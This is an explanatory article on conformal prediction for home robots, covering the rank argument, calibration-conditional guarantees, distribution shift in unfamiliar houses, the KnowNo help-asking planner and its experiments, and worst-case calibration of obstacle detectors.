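# Conformal Prediction for Home Robots: What Its Guarantees Mean in an Unfamiliar House

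## Conformal prediction and the assumption it rests on

Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that gives a machine-learning model's output a known error rate. A model on its own gives an answer and a confidence level that is often misleading. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that includes the right one at a rate the user fixes in advance, such as 90%. This rate is called the coverage. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s on. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace its most widely used version, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

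Roboticists first used the method for tasks such as detecting faults and predicting trajectories. They later applied it to the language models that plan for robots, because these models can be confidently wrong. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot acts if the prediction set contains only one option, and asks for help if it contains both bowls. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built a planner called KnowNo on this rule. To their knowledge, it was the first use of conformal prediction in planning with a language model.

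A developer sets the error rate using labelled cases from some kitchens, but a customer then uses the robot in a house nobody tested. There are four views of what the 90% guarantee means there: that it already covers new homes, that engineers can correct for the difference in advance, that the robot can restore the guarantee by learning in the home, and that no such guarantee covers objects nobody foresaw. The disagreement stems from one assumption in the proof, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

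### From scores to a prediction set

Split conformal prediction starts with a trained model, which stays fixed, and a calibration set of N labelled cases not used to train it. For a home robot, a case might be a picture of a counter, an instruction, and the option the person meant. The procedure has four steps.

1. Give each calibration case a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly the model did on the true answer. A usual choice is one minus the confidence the model gave to the right option.
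2. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold. Here ε is the error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new situation, score every candidate answer as if it were the right one, and keep those that score at or below the threshold. These form the prediction set.

Take N = 19 and ε = 0.1, with scores made up for the purpose:

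0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.61, 0.74, 0.93

Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.74. An option therefore stays in the set if the model gives it a confidence of at least 0.26. When the owner asks for the bowl in the microwave, the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal one, 0.10 to a glass one and 0.05 to anything else. Only the plastic and metal bowls reach 0.26, so the robot asks which bowl. If the model had given 0.92 to the plastic bowl, the set would have contained only that option and the robot would have gone ahead.

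The "+1" in step 3 matters when there are few calibration cases. With ten cases, the obvious threshold for 90% coverage would be the ninth smallest score, but that gives only 9/11, or 82%. The formula gives the tenth, for 10/11, or 91%. With eight cases, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist. By convention it is then set to infinity, so every option stays in and the robot always asks.

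### The rank argument

The new case's score is the score of its true answer, which the robot does not know. Together with the 19 old scores, it makes 20. If no two scores are equal and the 20 cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 20. The true answer is in the prediction set exactly when its score is at or below the threshold, which happens exactly when the score's rank is 18 or lower. The probability of that is 18/20, so the coverage is 90%.

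*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the general result that the new score has probability k/(N+1) of being no larger than the k-th smallest of the N old ones. Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(N+1), so the prediction sets are no larger than the model's errors require.

The same computation works as a significance test on each option. An option's p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own, plus one, divided by N+1. The option stays in the prediction set only if its p-value is greater than ε. The metal bowl scores 0.70, and two calibration scores are at least that high, so its p-value is 3/20 = 0.15 and it stays. The glass bowl scores 0.90, which gives a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10, so it is dropped. In effect, the test checks whether the situation, with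 that option as its answer, would be unusual among the calibration cases.

Exchangeability is a little weaker than the more familiar assumption of independent draws from one distribution. If someone pulls objects from a drawer at random without putting them back, the draws depend on each other, but every order is equally likely, so the proof still holds. For infinite sequences the two assumptions are nearly equivalent, and *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) treats them as equivalent on the basis of a theorem of de Finetti. In practice, the two assumptions mean much the same for a robot maker: the new case has to come from the same source as the old ones.

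### One threshold, many tasks

The 90% in the rank argument is a marginal guarantee, averaged over every calibration set the developer might have collected and every case the robot might then meet. But a household's robot uses a single threshold, computed from a single calibration set. If the 19 cases in that set happened to be easy, the threshold will be too low for every task that follows.

If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage from a randomly drawn calibration set follows exactly a Beta distribution with parameters k and N+1−k, where k is the rank of the threshold. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail gives the frequency of calibration sets that produce low coverage. For the example above, the distribution is Beta(18, 2), whose mean is the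 guaranteed 0.9. But about 42% of calibration sets of that size leave the robot with coverage below 90%, about 8% leave it below 80%, and about 1% below 70%. A product therefore needs far more than nineteen calibration cases, even though the theorem holds with nineteen.

The remedy is a calibration-conditional guarantee, which holds for the one calibration set actually collected, with a confidence of 1−δ. The developer calibrates at a stricter error level ε̂ than the target ε, so that even an unlucky set clears the target. In the form that Ren and colleagues use, the coverage given the calibration set is, with confidence 1−δ, at least

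Beta⁻¹(δ; N+1−v, v), with v = ⌊(N+1)ε̂⌋,

where Beta⁻¹(δ; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) variable falls with probability δ, and the brackets mean rounding down.

They work with N = 400 and δ = 0.01. Suppose the target is 0.85:

| Calibration level ε̂ | v | Threshold (rank among 400 scores) | Coverage that 99% of calibration sets reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60 | 341st | about 0.81 |
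| 0.113 | 45 | 356th | about 0.848 |
| 0.11 | 44 | 357th | about 0.851 |

At the naive level of 0.15, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below the 85% target, and one in a hundred gives coverage below about 81%. Raising that lower bound above 85% means reducing the level to about 0.11, which brings average coverage to 357/401, or 89%. The four extra points make it nearly sure that coverage reaches 85%, but the robot's prediction sets are larger and it asks more questions. More data reduces the extra coverage needed, but slowly, because the spread shrinks with the square root of N. Halving the spread takes four times as many labelled cases.

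Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability is not enough for this stronger guarantee, because the quantiles of the calibration scores must come close to their true values, and only independent draws ensure that.

Both guarantees still average over test cases, which is the most important limitation for a robot in one particular home. Suppose 80% of a robot's tasks involve crockery and 20% involve cleaning products, with coverage of 98% on the crockery tasks and 58% on the others. Average coverage is 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds. Collecting more cases in the same proportions does not close the gap between the two kinds of task.

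A developer can compute a separate threshold for each group of cases, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives the stated coverage within every group. This works well when there are few groups and each has plenty of calibration cases. A group with no calibration cases gets an infinite threshold, so if each home is its own group, the robot would ask about everything in a house nobody has tested. When situations vary continuously, a developer can't guarantee coverage for every individual situation without making further assumptions or accepting uselessly large sets.

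### What the guarantee needs

Conformal prediction keeps its coverage guarantee even with a poor model, but the robot has to ask for help more often. The rank argument uses only the order of the scores, so the model's confidences can be inflated, biased or wrong. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced the language model in one of their kitchen experiments with GPT-3.5, which strongly favoured options D and E over A and B. The planner still met its 85% target, reaching 87%, by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the better model.

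This robustness also means that a robot can achieve high coverage without being useful. A robot that lists every conceivable option nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time has 90% coverage. Coverage is informative only alongside the size of the sets, which depends on the model and the choice of score.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, however well the score is designed. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the failure with records of Australian electricity use, where the data drift over time and the standard method's coverage stays far below its 90% target for a long stretch. Robot data can also drift for many reasons. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds to flag failures of a two-armed robot, lists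 changing surroundings, operators' behaviour, worn hardware and sensor drift, and acknowledges that the guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment.

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) comes closest to a direct test in new buildings. Its software agents follow written directions through photographed interiors, one viewpoint at a time. Because the steps of a route depend on each other, the researchers treat each route as one case and score it by its worst step. A route counts as covered only if the prediction set contained the correct move at every step. Over 300 random splits of the routes into calibration and test sets, average coverage was within 0.0017 of the target. When the researchers calibrated in buildings the agents knew from training and tested in buildings they had never seen, coverage fell below the target in five of the six pairings of agent and dataset.

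That is good evidence that the assumption matters in practice, though it probably overstates the damage from new buildings alone. The agents had trained in the calibration buildings, so their scores there were likely better than they would have been in unfamiliar ones. A developer who calibrates in buildings kept out of training would avoid that part of the loss. On a laxer measure, the average share of correct moves covered along a route, the method stayed above target even in the new buildings, but its sets were large. One agent with a 90% target kept an average of 6.7 possible moves per step, which doesn't narrow the choice much.

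### What changes in an unfamiliar house

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the calibration cases and the distribution of the cases the robot meets in use. A new house can cause several kinds of shift, which weaken the conformal guarantee in different ways.

The mildest kind of shift is a change in how often familiar things turn up. The robot with 98% coverage on crockery and 58% on cleaning products might go to a household that mostly wants the bathroom cleaned. If cleaning products make up 60% of its tasks there, its overall coverage falls from 90% to 74%, even though the model, the threshold and the objects are the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the mix of situations has changed but the right answer in each situation has not. Corrections handle this kind best, because a developer who knows the new mix can reweight the old cases to match it.

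Owners can also mean different things by the same words. "Put the leftovers away" means the fridge in one house and the compost bin in another, even with the same dish on the same counter. The input matches a calibration case and only the right answer differs, so the shift can't be detected from the scene. Calibrating with many owners accounts for these differences on average. But any one owner means the same thing every evening, so if the prediction set leaves out the compost bin once, it will probably leave it out every time.

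The robot can also cause a shift by moving, which is called closed-loop shift. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens in navigation. A developer calibrates the obstacle detector on recordings of what the robot sees along its usual paths, and the detector then draws larger boxes around the furniture. The planner steers around the larger boxes, so the robot takes new paths and sees the furniture from angles that are not in the recordings. In a home, it might take a wider path around the dining table and see the chairs from behind, half hidden. In 100 simulated test rooms, a detector calibrated on average views missed obstacles more often than allowed at every error limit tested. Those rooms came from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, so this shift does not require an unfamiliar house. The paper's method, which calibrates on the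 worst view in each room, stayed within its limits.

The hardest case is an object of a kind that appears neither in the calibration cases nor in the robot's list of labels. For example, a robot tidying a desk might find an unopened insulin pen, which belongs in the fridge. Its detector has no label for insulin pens, so it reports a pen. The language model then proposes places for a pen, such as the drawer or the pot by the lamp. It doesn't propose the fridge, so no threshold can keep the fridge as an option. KnowNo adds a catch-all choice, "an option not listed here", but the language model would have to give it enough confidence based on a description that reads "pen". Ren and colleagues say their main limitation is that the guarantee assumes the text given to the language model fully describes the objects.

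## How KnowNo decides when to ask for help

KnowNo applies its threshold to text consisting of a written description of the scene, the owner's instruction, and a short list of actions that a language model proposes. Ren and colleagues, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, presented the planner at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2023. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) still use it as their example of a system that bounds the risk of failure without checking each action, "under the conformal prediction assumptions". The language models inside KnowNo date from 2023, so its success rates and help rates are out of date. Its algorithm and proofs work with any model, and the later dispute is about them.

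The planner is meant to make the robot succeed at a rate the user chooses, while asking for as little help as that rate allows. Its designers call these two aims together uncertainty alignment. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) gives the example of a user who would tolerate far fewer errors from a surgical robot than from one cleaning a living room.

### From a scene to five options

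A language model gives a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives an unreliable score for a whole written plan, because each extra token multiplies in another number below one, so longer plans tend to score lower whatever they mean. Probability is also split between different wordings of the same action, such as "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it". KnowNo avoids both problems by presenting the possible actions as a multiple-choice question, which the model answers with a single letter.

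1. The program writes down the objects in view, usually from the output of an object detector.
2. It adds the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes, and the language model proposes four next actions that differ in meaning.
3. The program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five so that no kind of answer always has the same letter.
4. It asks the model which option is correct. The probabilities that the model gives to the five letters as its next token are the confidences.
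5. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches the cutoff, which is one minus the calibrated threshold.
6. If one option remains, a lower-level controller carries it out. Otherwise the robot turns the remaining options into a question, such as "Which one, plastic or metal?", and waits for an answer.

The multiple-choice format lets the robot ask for help less often. Ren and colleagues compared it with a version that calibrates on the probability of the whole sentence, using simulated tabletop tasks and an 85% target. When the instruction was vague about how many objects to move, the sentence version asked for help on every task and kept an average of 4.06 options, while KnowNo asked on 79% of tasks and kept an average of 2.17. When the instruction was vague about what an object was called, the sentence version asked on 32% of tasks and KnowNo on 18%. Correcting the sentence score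 for length did not improve the results, so length can't be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model's confidences are also more accurate when it answers a multiple-choice question.

### The bowl in the microwave

The two-bowl example comes from the paper by Ren and colleagues that introduced KnowNo. In it, the plastic bowl gets a confidence of 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41. Both exceed the cutoff of 0.21, so the robot asks for help. The table below applies the same cutoff to four situations, using invented confidences.

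| Option | "The bowl", plastic one meant | "The plastic bowl" | "The bowl", plastic one meant, model overconfident | "The bowl", unlisted glass one meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in microwave | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Metal bowl in microwave | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Plastic bowl in recycling bin | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Metal bowl in landfill bin | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
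| An option not listed here | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Options kept | plastic, metal | plastic | metal | plastic, metal, not listed |
| What the robot does | asks | heats the plastic bowl | heats the metal bowl | asks |

In the third situation, the model is confident and wrong. The metal bowl is the only option left, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking the owner, and the microwave starts sparking. KnowNo can't detect this mistake from the model's confidence scores. It can only keep such mistakes rare, by setting the cutoff low enough that the right option is kept in most calibration cases.

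The fifth option, "an option not listed here," is for cases like the last situation, where the owner means a glass bowl that the language model left out of its list. Because this option reaches the cutoff, the robot asks, the owner names the glass bowl, and the robot continues with that. This works only if the model gives the fifth option a high enough score.

### From coverage to finished tasks

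For tasks with a single step, Proposition 1 in the paper connects the coverage of prediction sets to task completion, which is what an owner cares about.

Ren and colleagues define a scenario as an environment, an instruction and the goal the person has in mind. The robot observes the scene and gets the instruction, which may fit several goals. Scenarios come from a distribution that can be unknown, provided that independent samples can be drawn from it. The proposition states that, with confidence 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the robot completes at least a fraction 1−ε of new scenarios from that distribution.

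The proof assumes that when the robot asks for help, the person picks the right option if it is in the set and otherwise stops the robot. If the set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out, and if the set also contains other options, the person picks the right one. The task can therefore fail only when the set leaves out the right option, and calibration limits the probability of that to ε.

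The proposition counts all failures equally, though some are much worse than others in a home. If the robot offers two wrong options, the person stops it and the task is left unfinished. If the set contains only one option and it is wrong, the robot acts on it without warning. At an 85% target, the bound allows up to 15% of tasks to fail, and all of those failures could happen without warning. A wrong bowl in the microwave also counts the same as a wrong can of soda. A user can choose a stricter target, but it applies to every task in the distribution, so the robot also asks more questions about soda.

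Samani and Atkeson group KnowNo with an older family of methods called adjustable autonomy. In the classical version, the machine hands a decision to a person when the expected improvement outweighs the burden and delay of doing so. KnowNo asks whenever more than one option qualifies, without weighing these factors, so it applies the same rule to a question about a hot stove as to one about a bag of chips.

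The second part of Proposition 1 is about minimizing help. If the model's confidences equal the true probabilities, no other method with the same coverage produces smaller prediction sets on average. This is a strong condition, since models are often miscalibrated. Set size is also only a proxy for the number of questions. Two robots can both keep two options on average, but one that always keeps two asks every time, while one that keeps one option half the time and three the other half asks half as often. The authors name reducing interruptions by producing more single-option sets as a goal for later work.

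### Tasks with several steps

Most household jobs take several steps, and the single-step proof does not apply to them. Each action changes what the robot sees next, so the contexts within a job are not independent samples.

One fix is to split the allowed error rate between the steps. For a three-step job with a 75% target, each step could have an error rate of a third of 25%, which means about 92% coverage at every step. This meets the target but is stricter than necessary when errors cluster. If the robot is confused about the first and second objects in the same job, this method counts two errors even though only one job has failed. Ren and colleagues criticise some earlier uses of conformal prediction in robotics as too conservative for this reason.

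KnowNo treats the whole job as one case. For each calibration job, the researchers record the model's confidence in the right option at every step and keep the lowest value as the job's score. Suppose the robot has to sort an egg, a donut and a mango, and the model's confidences in the right plate are 0.82, 0.64 and 0.24 (again, invented numbers). The job's score is 0.24. The researchers then calibrate as before, using the scores from 400 jobs.

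This gives prediction sets of whole action sequences, which a robot can't use directly because at the first step it hasn't yet seen the later steps. Using the minimum solves this problem, because the lowest of several numbers reaches a cutoff exactly when they all do. A sequence is therefore in the job-level set exactly when each of its actions is in the set for its step, so the robot can apply the same cutoff at each step without looking ahead. By Proposition 2, the robot then completes at least a share 1−ε of whole jobs, with the same confidence 1−δ.

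KnowNo's bound holds even though the robot's mistakes can lead to scenes unlike any in the calibration set. The calibration jobs record what the robot sees when every earlier action was correct, so they don't show the table after the robot has put the mango on the wrong plate. This is the same closed-loop shift that causes problems for obstacle detectors. In KnowNo, as long as the prediction set has contained the right action at every step so far, the robot has done the right thing, alone or with help, and the next scene follows the same distribution as in calibration. Once a set leaves out the right action, later scenes may drift from that distribution, but the job already counts as a failure under the bound.

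This reasoning applies only to mistakes in the plan. If the robot chooses the right plate but drops the egg on the way, the next scene is also unlike the calibration scenes, and the calibration has not counted that job as a failure. The job-level guarantee also makes the robot ask more questions, because a job's hardest step determines its score, and the resulting cutoff then applies to the easy steps as well.

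### When several answers are right

If someone asks for a soda and there is a Coke and a Sprite on the counter, either will do. Proposition 3 therefore requires the prediction set to contain only one acceptable option, since requiring all of them would produce large sets and needless questions. For each calibration case, the researchers treat the acceptable option with the highest model confidence as the single right answer. Because they apply the same rule to every case, independent cases remain independent. The earlier proof therefore still applies, and the set contains the highest-confidence acceptable option at the guaranteed rate.

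In one kitchen test, the instruction was to bring something to drink, and the counter held a bottled tea, a RedBull and a Pepsi. KnowNo kept only the tea as an option and fetched it without asking. The rule can still lead to needless questions. If both the tea and the Pepsi had reached the cutoff, the robot would have asked which to bring, even though either would have satisfied the instruction.

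Jobs with several steps and several right answers need more care, because an early choice changes which later choices are right. A robot that has to pick up three blocks can take them in any order, and the possible orders form a tree. Proposition 4 follows one branch of this tree, taking at each step the acceptable option in which the model has the most confidence, given the choices already made. The researchers calibrate on that branch alone, so a person who helps the robot has to stay on it too. The robot's options are therefore listed in order of the model's confidence, and the person is asked to choose the highest acceptable one. An owner is unlikely to know or care about this rule, and one who prefers the third option and picks it when a higher one is acceptable takes the robot to a scene that the calibration does not cover.

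### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation and on three physical robot set-ups, mainly using Google's PaLM-2L as the language model. They compared KnowNo with several simpler ways of deciding when to ask for help, including Simple Set and No Help. Simple Set adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes the target, which would work if the confidences were accurate. No Help always carries out the model's first choice.

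In the simulation, a robot arm moved three blocks and three bowls, in three colours, around a table. The researchers made each instruction vague in one of three ways. Attribute instructions used odd names, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Numeric instructions used vague amounts, such as "a few" blocks. Spatial instructions were to put one object next to another, without specifying which side the person had in mind. Each type had its own distribution of scenarios and its own calibration set of 400 scenarios, and the researchers ran 200 trials of each method per type.

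At an 85% target, KnowNo's success rates were closest to the target overall, and the simpler methods missed it by more as the instructions became vaguer. A method that prompts the model to write its own prediction set achieved only 35% success on the spatial tasks. KnowNo asked for help on 18% of attribute tasks, 69% of spatial tasks and 79% of numeric tasks. It needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set at the same success rate. An ensemble that queried the model 20 times per question, with varied examples, did well at looser targets but used 20 times as much computation. In some scenarios none of its 20 attempts produced the right answer, so asking for more help could not raise its success rate above a certain level.

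The physical tests were closer to housework. In the sorting task, a robot arm put three toy food items on two plates according to a simulated person's likes and dislikes. The language model was given only some of these preferences. The target was 75% over whole jobs. In the kitchen task, a mobile robot at a counter in an office kitchen, next to drawers and waste bins, fetched, stored or threw away objects. The target was 85%. In the results for both tasks below, "plan" is the share of trials in which the robot chose correctly, and "task" is the share in which it also finished the job.

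| Test | Method | Target | Plan | Task | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.72 | 0.58 of steps, 0.92 of trials |
| Sorting | Simple Set | tuned to match | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.04 | 0.72 of steps, all trials |
| Sorting | No Help | none | 0.41 | 0.38 | – | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | tuned to match | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
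| Kitchen | No Help | none | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0 |

KnowNo hit its target in both experiments. But in the sorting experiment, 38 correct plans out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 63% and 86%, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than this experiment. The experiment does show well how much help the robot needed. It needed help in 92% of the sorting trials to get three quarters of them right, and would have planned 41% correctly without help.

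The comparison with Simple Set favours KnowNo. In the sorting task, Simple Set matched KnowNo's success only when the researchers set its nominal target to 58%, and a user would have had no way of knowing to choose that number. With the target set to the intended 75%, Simple Set asked for help on 87% of steps, compared with 58% for KnowNo.

In the kitchen, the robot chose the right action in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, because its grasping and placing worked about 86% of the time. Multiplying 0.87 by 0.86 gives about 0.75, close to the observed rate. An owner who had asked for 85% success would have got 76% without the guarantee being broken, because it covers only the choice of action. Physical failures were much rarer in sorting, where the arm failed to pick up or place an item in only one of KnowNo's 50 trials.

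A third physical set-up had two arms, each able to reach only part of a table. Every instruction was ambiguous, often about which arm to use. With an 85% target, KnowNo planned correctly 84% of the time and asked for help 92% of the time. In ten trials on the real arms, it succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times.

The researchers also repeated the kitchen planning with other language models, without running the robot. GPT-3.5 met the target only by asking for help more often, and its prediction sets grew to an average of 2.50 options. A version of PaLM-2L with extra training in following instructions reached 86% with the same help rate as the original, and its prediction sets were smaller, averaging 1.86 options.

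In one of the kitchen successes, the counter held a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips, and the instruction was to put the soda in the drawer. With two sodas and two drawers, there were four plausible readings. KnowNo kept only the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person meant. The authors point out this example and attribute it to the model's bias towards top drawers. Calibration allows for both the right and wrong guesses this bias produces over a distribution in which both drawers are equally likely. In a household that keeps its soda in the middle drawer, the same bias would produce only wrong guesses.

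### Harder kitchen tasks

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, checked whether these results depend on easy tasks. They first repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on KnowNo's own list of 300 kitchen tasks and got a success rate of 79% with a help rate of 80%, which they consider consistent with the original. They suspect that KnowNo scores well there because the tasks are simple and uniform, each with one step and three or four objects in the scene.

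AmbiK contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear instruction and a nearly identical vague one, such as "pour it into a ceramic mug" and "pour it into a mug". The scenes draw on more than 750 items, and each contains at least a dozen, plus fixtures such as the fridge and the sink. AmbiK also separates kinds of vagueness. For example, a robot should ask which mug its owner would like, but not whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad.

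KnowNo and two related methods did badly on these tasks when Ivanova and colleagues calibrated them on 100 examples and tested them on 800. Most combinations of method and model asked for help either almost never or almost always, and the prediction sets were usually about the same size for the clear and vague tasks in a pair. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 did not improve KnowNo's results. In most cases, prompting the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate sets than the conformal methods did. The researchers attribute the poor results to overconfidence. The models, especially GPT models, put almost all their probability on one option, so the probabilities give little information about when a question would be useful.

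These results don't contradict KnowNo's theorem, because AmbiK scores answers differently. Its main score is the share of keywords from the intended action that appear in the prediction set. When the list lacks the intended action, KnowNo counts "an option not listed here" as the right answer, but a keyword search would not. The results do count against KnowNo's second aim, which is to ask for as little help as possible. Conformal calibration can control the error rate, but a model whose confidences don't distinguish vague instructions from clear ones will ask for help at the wrong times, whatever the threshold.

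### What the guarantee takes for granted

Ren and colleagues state four conditions under which their propositions hold, and they had to arrange their experiments with some care to satisfy them.

- New scenarios must be independent draws from the distribution that produced the calibration set. The researchers met this condition by writing the distributions themselves and drawing both calibration and test scenarios from them.
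- The text must fully describe the objects. The detector in the sorting task often confused dark items such as the toy peanut butter and the toy meat patty, so the researchers changed the distribution to keep such items out of the same scene. They used one of two ready-made detectors in every setting except the kitchen.
- The robot must be able to carry out the actions. The researchers stuck clear tape on the toy donut, the waffle and some other items so that the arm's suction cup could hold them. For hard kitchen tasks, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, they took the objects' positions as known and scripted the movements.
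- The person must answer faithfully. The experiments assume this throughout. Ren and colleagues describe truthful help as what converts the coverage guarantee into a guarantee about completed tasks, and they leave human error to later work.

These arrangements are not unusual for a laboratory, and the paper reports all of them, but each removed a problem that the robot would face in a home. For example, owners don't sort their groceries to help the robot's detector tell the jars apart.

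### How narrow the tested distributions were

A guarantee over a distribution of scenarios applies only to scenarios drawn from that distribution. In the simulation, the scenarios came from a template. A goal combined a verb (put, place or move), a number or colour, the word "block" or "bowl", a position, and a target object in one of three colours. The instruction was the same sentence with a vague term from a fixed list swapped in, such as "cuboid" for block, "navy" for blue or "a handful of" for three. The paper's sample code picks an environment, a goal and an instruction at random from such lists.

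The sorting task used 28 toy items, 14 that the simulated person liked and 14 that they disliked. The language model received five examples of each. Most of the remaining items followed a pattern it could guess, in which the person liked fruit, vegetables and eggs and disliked sweets and fast food. A few did not, such as the mango. The person disliked both peaches and mangoes, but the examples included only the peach.

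The kitchen distribution looks the most like a home, but it is small. It contains 18 objects: seven drinks, four kinds of chips, an apple, an orange, an energy bar, a clean sponge, a dirty sponge, a metal bowl and a plastic bowl. Each scene had three of them on the counter. The instructions were of seven equally likely types, from "Bring me a Coke" to requests for "something with a kick", for which either RedBull or jalapeño chips would do. GPT-4 wrote the more inventive instructions.

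With lists this short, a test task may well repeat one from calibration. If 400 calibration cases were drawn evenly from 300 kitchen tasks, about three quarters of the tasks would appear among them. The theorem allows repeats because it concerns new draws from the same distribution, so they are not a flaw in the experiment, but they do make the success rates evidence about familiar objects in a familiar kitchen. Samani and Atkeson point out more generally that tests before deployment estimate a language model's reliability only for inputs like those tested, and they advise testing on inputs similar to those the system will receive in use.

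Each set-up also had its own distribution and its own threshold. The researchers did not reuse the sorting table's threshold in the office kitchen, or one kitchen's threshold in another, so the paper does not measure how KnowNo performs in a new house with a threshold set elsewhere.

In one passage, Ren and colleagues imagine a future robot that collects its calibration set by interacting with its user, for example at home, while the user reveals what they really meant each time. The calibration distribution would then come from the new house. They did not try this, but they report that labelling took them about an hour and a half for 400 single-step cases and about four hours for 400 jobs with several steps. An owner would have to do the same work as cases arose, and at ten requests a day, 400 would take 40 days. A smaller calibration set would be ready sooner, but the robot would ask more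 questions afterwards.

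## The view that a new home is one more draw from a population of homes

An owner would not have to label hundreds of tasks if the developer had calibrated on hundreds of homes. KnowNo's calibration set held 400 tasks for one office kitchen, so the rank argument applied to the next task in that kitchen. If the set instead holds one score from each of 400 homes, the same argument gives the promised coverage rate for the 401st home.

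People who hold this view do not regard an unfamiliar house as a distribution shift, because the calibration homes were just as unfamiliar to the robot when the developer scored it there. Exchangeability depends on how the new home was selected. Strange floor plans and objects do not violate it, provided that they are about as common among the calibration homes as among customers' homes. If one home in fifty contains something that makes the robot's detector fail, about eight of the 400 calibration homes will too. Their high scores will then raise the threshold or use up part of the allowed error, so nobody has to list the objects beforehand.

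*Perceive With Confidence*, by Dixit and colleagues, is based on this idea. It assumes only that the environments a robot will meet come from an unknown distribution, such as one over rooms, and that a finite number of independent samples can be drawn from it. New obstacle shapes and arrangements are then part of what varies between draws, so the guarantee extends to them.

### One score for a whole room

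The robot in this work has to cross a room without hitting anything. A pre-trained detector called 3DETR uses points measured by a depth camera to draw a three-dimensional box around each object it finds. Some boxes are too small or slightly misplaced, so the method enlarges all of them by a fixed margin, and calibration determines how large that margin has to be.

For each calibration room, the researchers know where the obstacles really are. They run the detector from many positions in the room and find the smallest margin at which the enlarged boxes enclose every visible obstacle from every position. In symbols, the room's nonconformity score is

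U = the smallest q such that A ⊆ B(s) + Δ(q) for every position s,

where A is the space inside the true boxes, B(s) is the space inside the boxes the detector draws from position s, and Δ(q) moves each face of those boxes outward by q. Suppose a room contains one chair, and the detector's box needs an extra 0.1 m when the robot is in front of the chair, 0.2 m from the side, and 0.6 m from behind, where a table hides half of it. The room's score is 0.6 m, even if the robot would normally pass in front.

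Taking the score from the worst position removes closed-loop shift, the change in viewpoints that the larger boxes cause. Calibration then bounds the probability that the boxes fail from at least one position. Whether this happens depends on the room, the detector and the margin, but not on the robot's route, so a developer can change the planner without calibrating again.

Dixit and colleagues checked this by making their planner put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance. They compared the worst-case method with a baseline calibrated on average views. Under the baseline, the robot mistook part of an obstacle for free space in 54% of simulated rooms before the change and 64% after it, while collisions fell from 14% to 2%. Under the worst-case method, such mistakes rose from 0% to 2% of rooms, and there were no collisions with either setting. The baseline's safety thus depended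 heavily on a planner setting that its calibration did not account for.

In practice, "every position" means 2,000 positions sampled in an 8 m by 8 m room, and the planner uses the same 2,000. The researchers also need the true box of every obstacle. Both are easy to get in simulation, but collecting them in hundreds of real living rooms would take a lot of work.

The calibration set contained 400 simulated rooms. The target was 85%, with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration set. The KnowNo example used the same numbers, so the threshold is again about the 357th smallest score. It was 0.73 m, compared with 0.02 m for the baseline, though an appendix to the paper gives 0.75 m and 0.05 m. Adding 0.73 m on every side makes a box around a half-metre-wide chair almost two metres wide.

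### From larger boxes to fewer collisions

Boxes this large would block the robot's way through many rooms, so the method shrinks the boxes as the robot moves. After each new view, the robot treats a spot as occupied only if it lies inside both the old occupied area and the new boxes. For example, a chair gets one large box when seen from the front and another when seen from the side, and the overlap is smaller than either. Dixit and colleagues call this a non-deterministic filter, and in their simulations it removed most of the excess area within a few updates.

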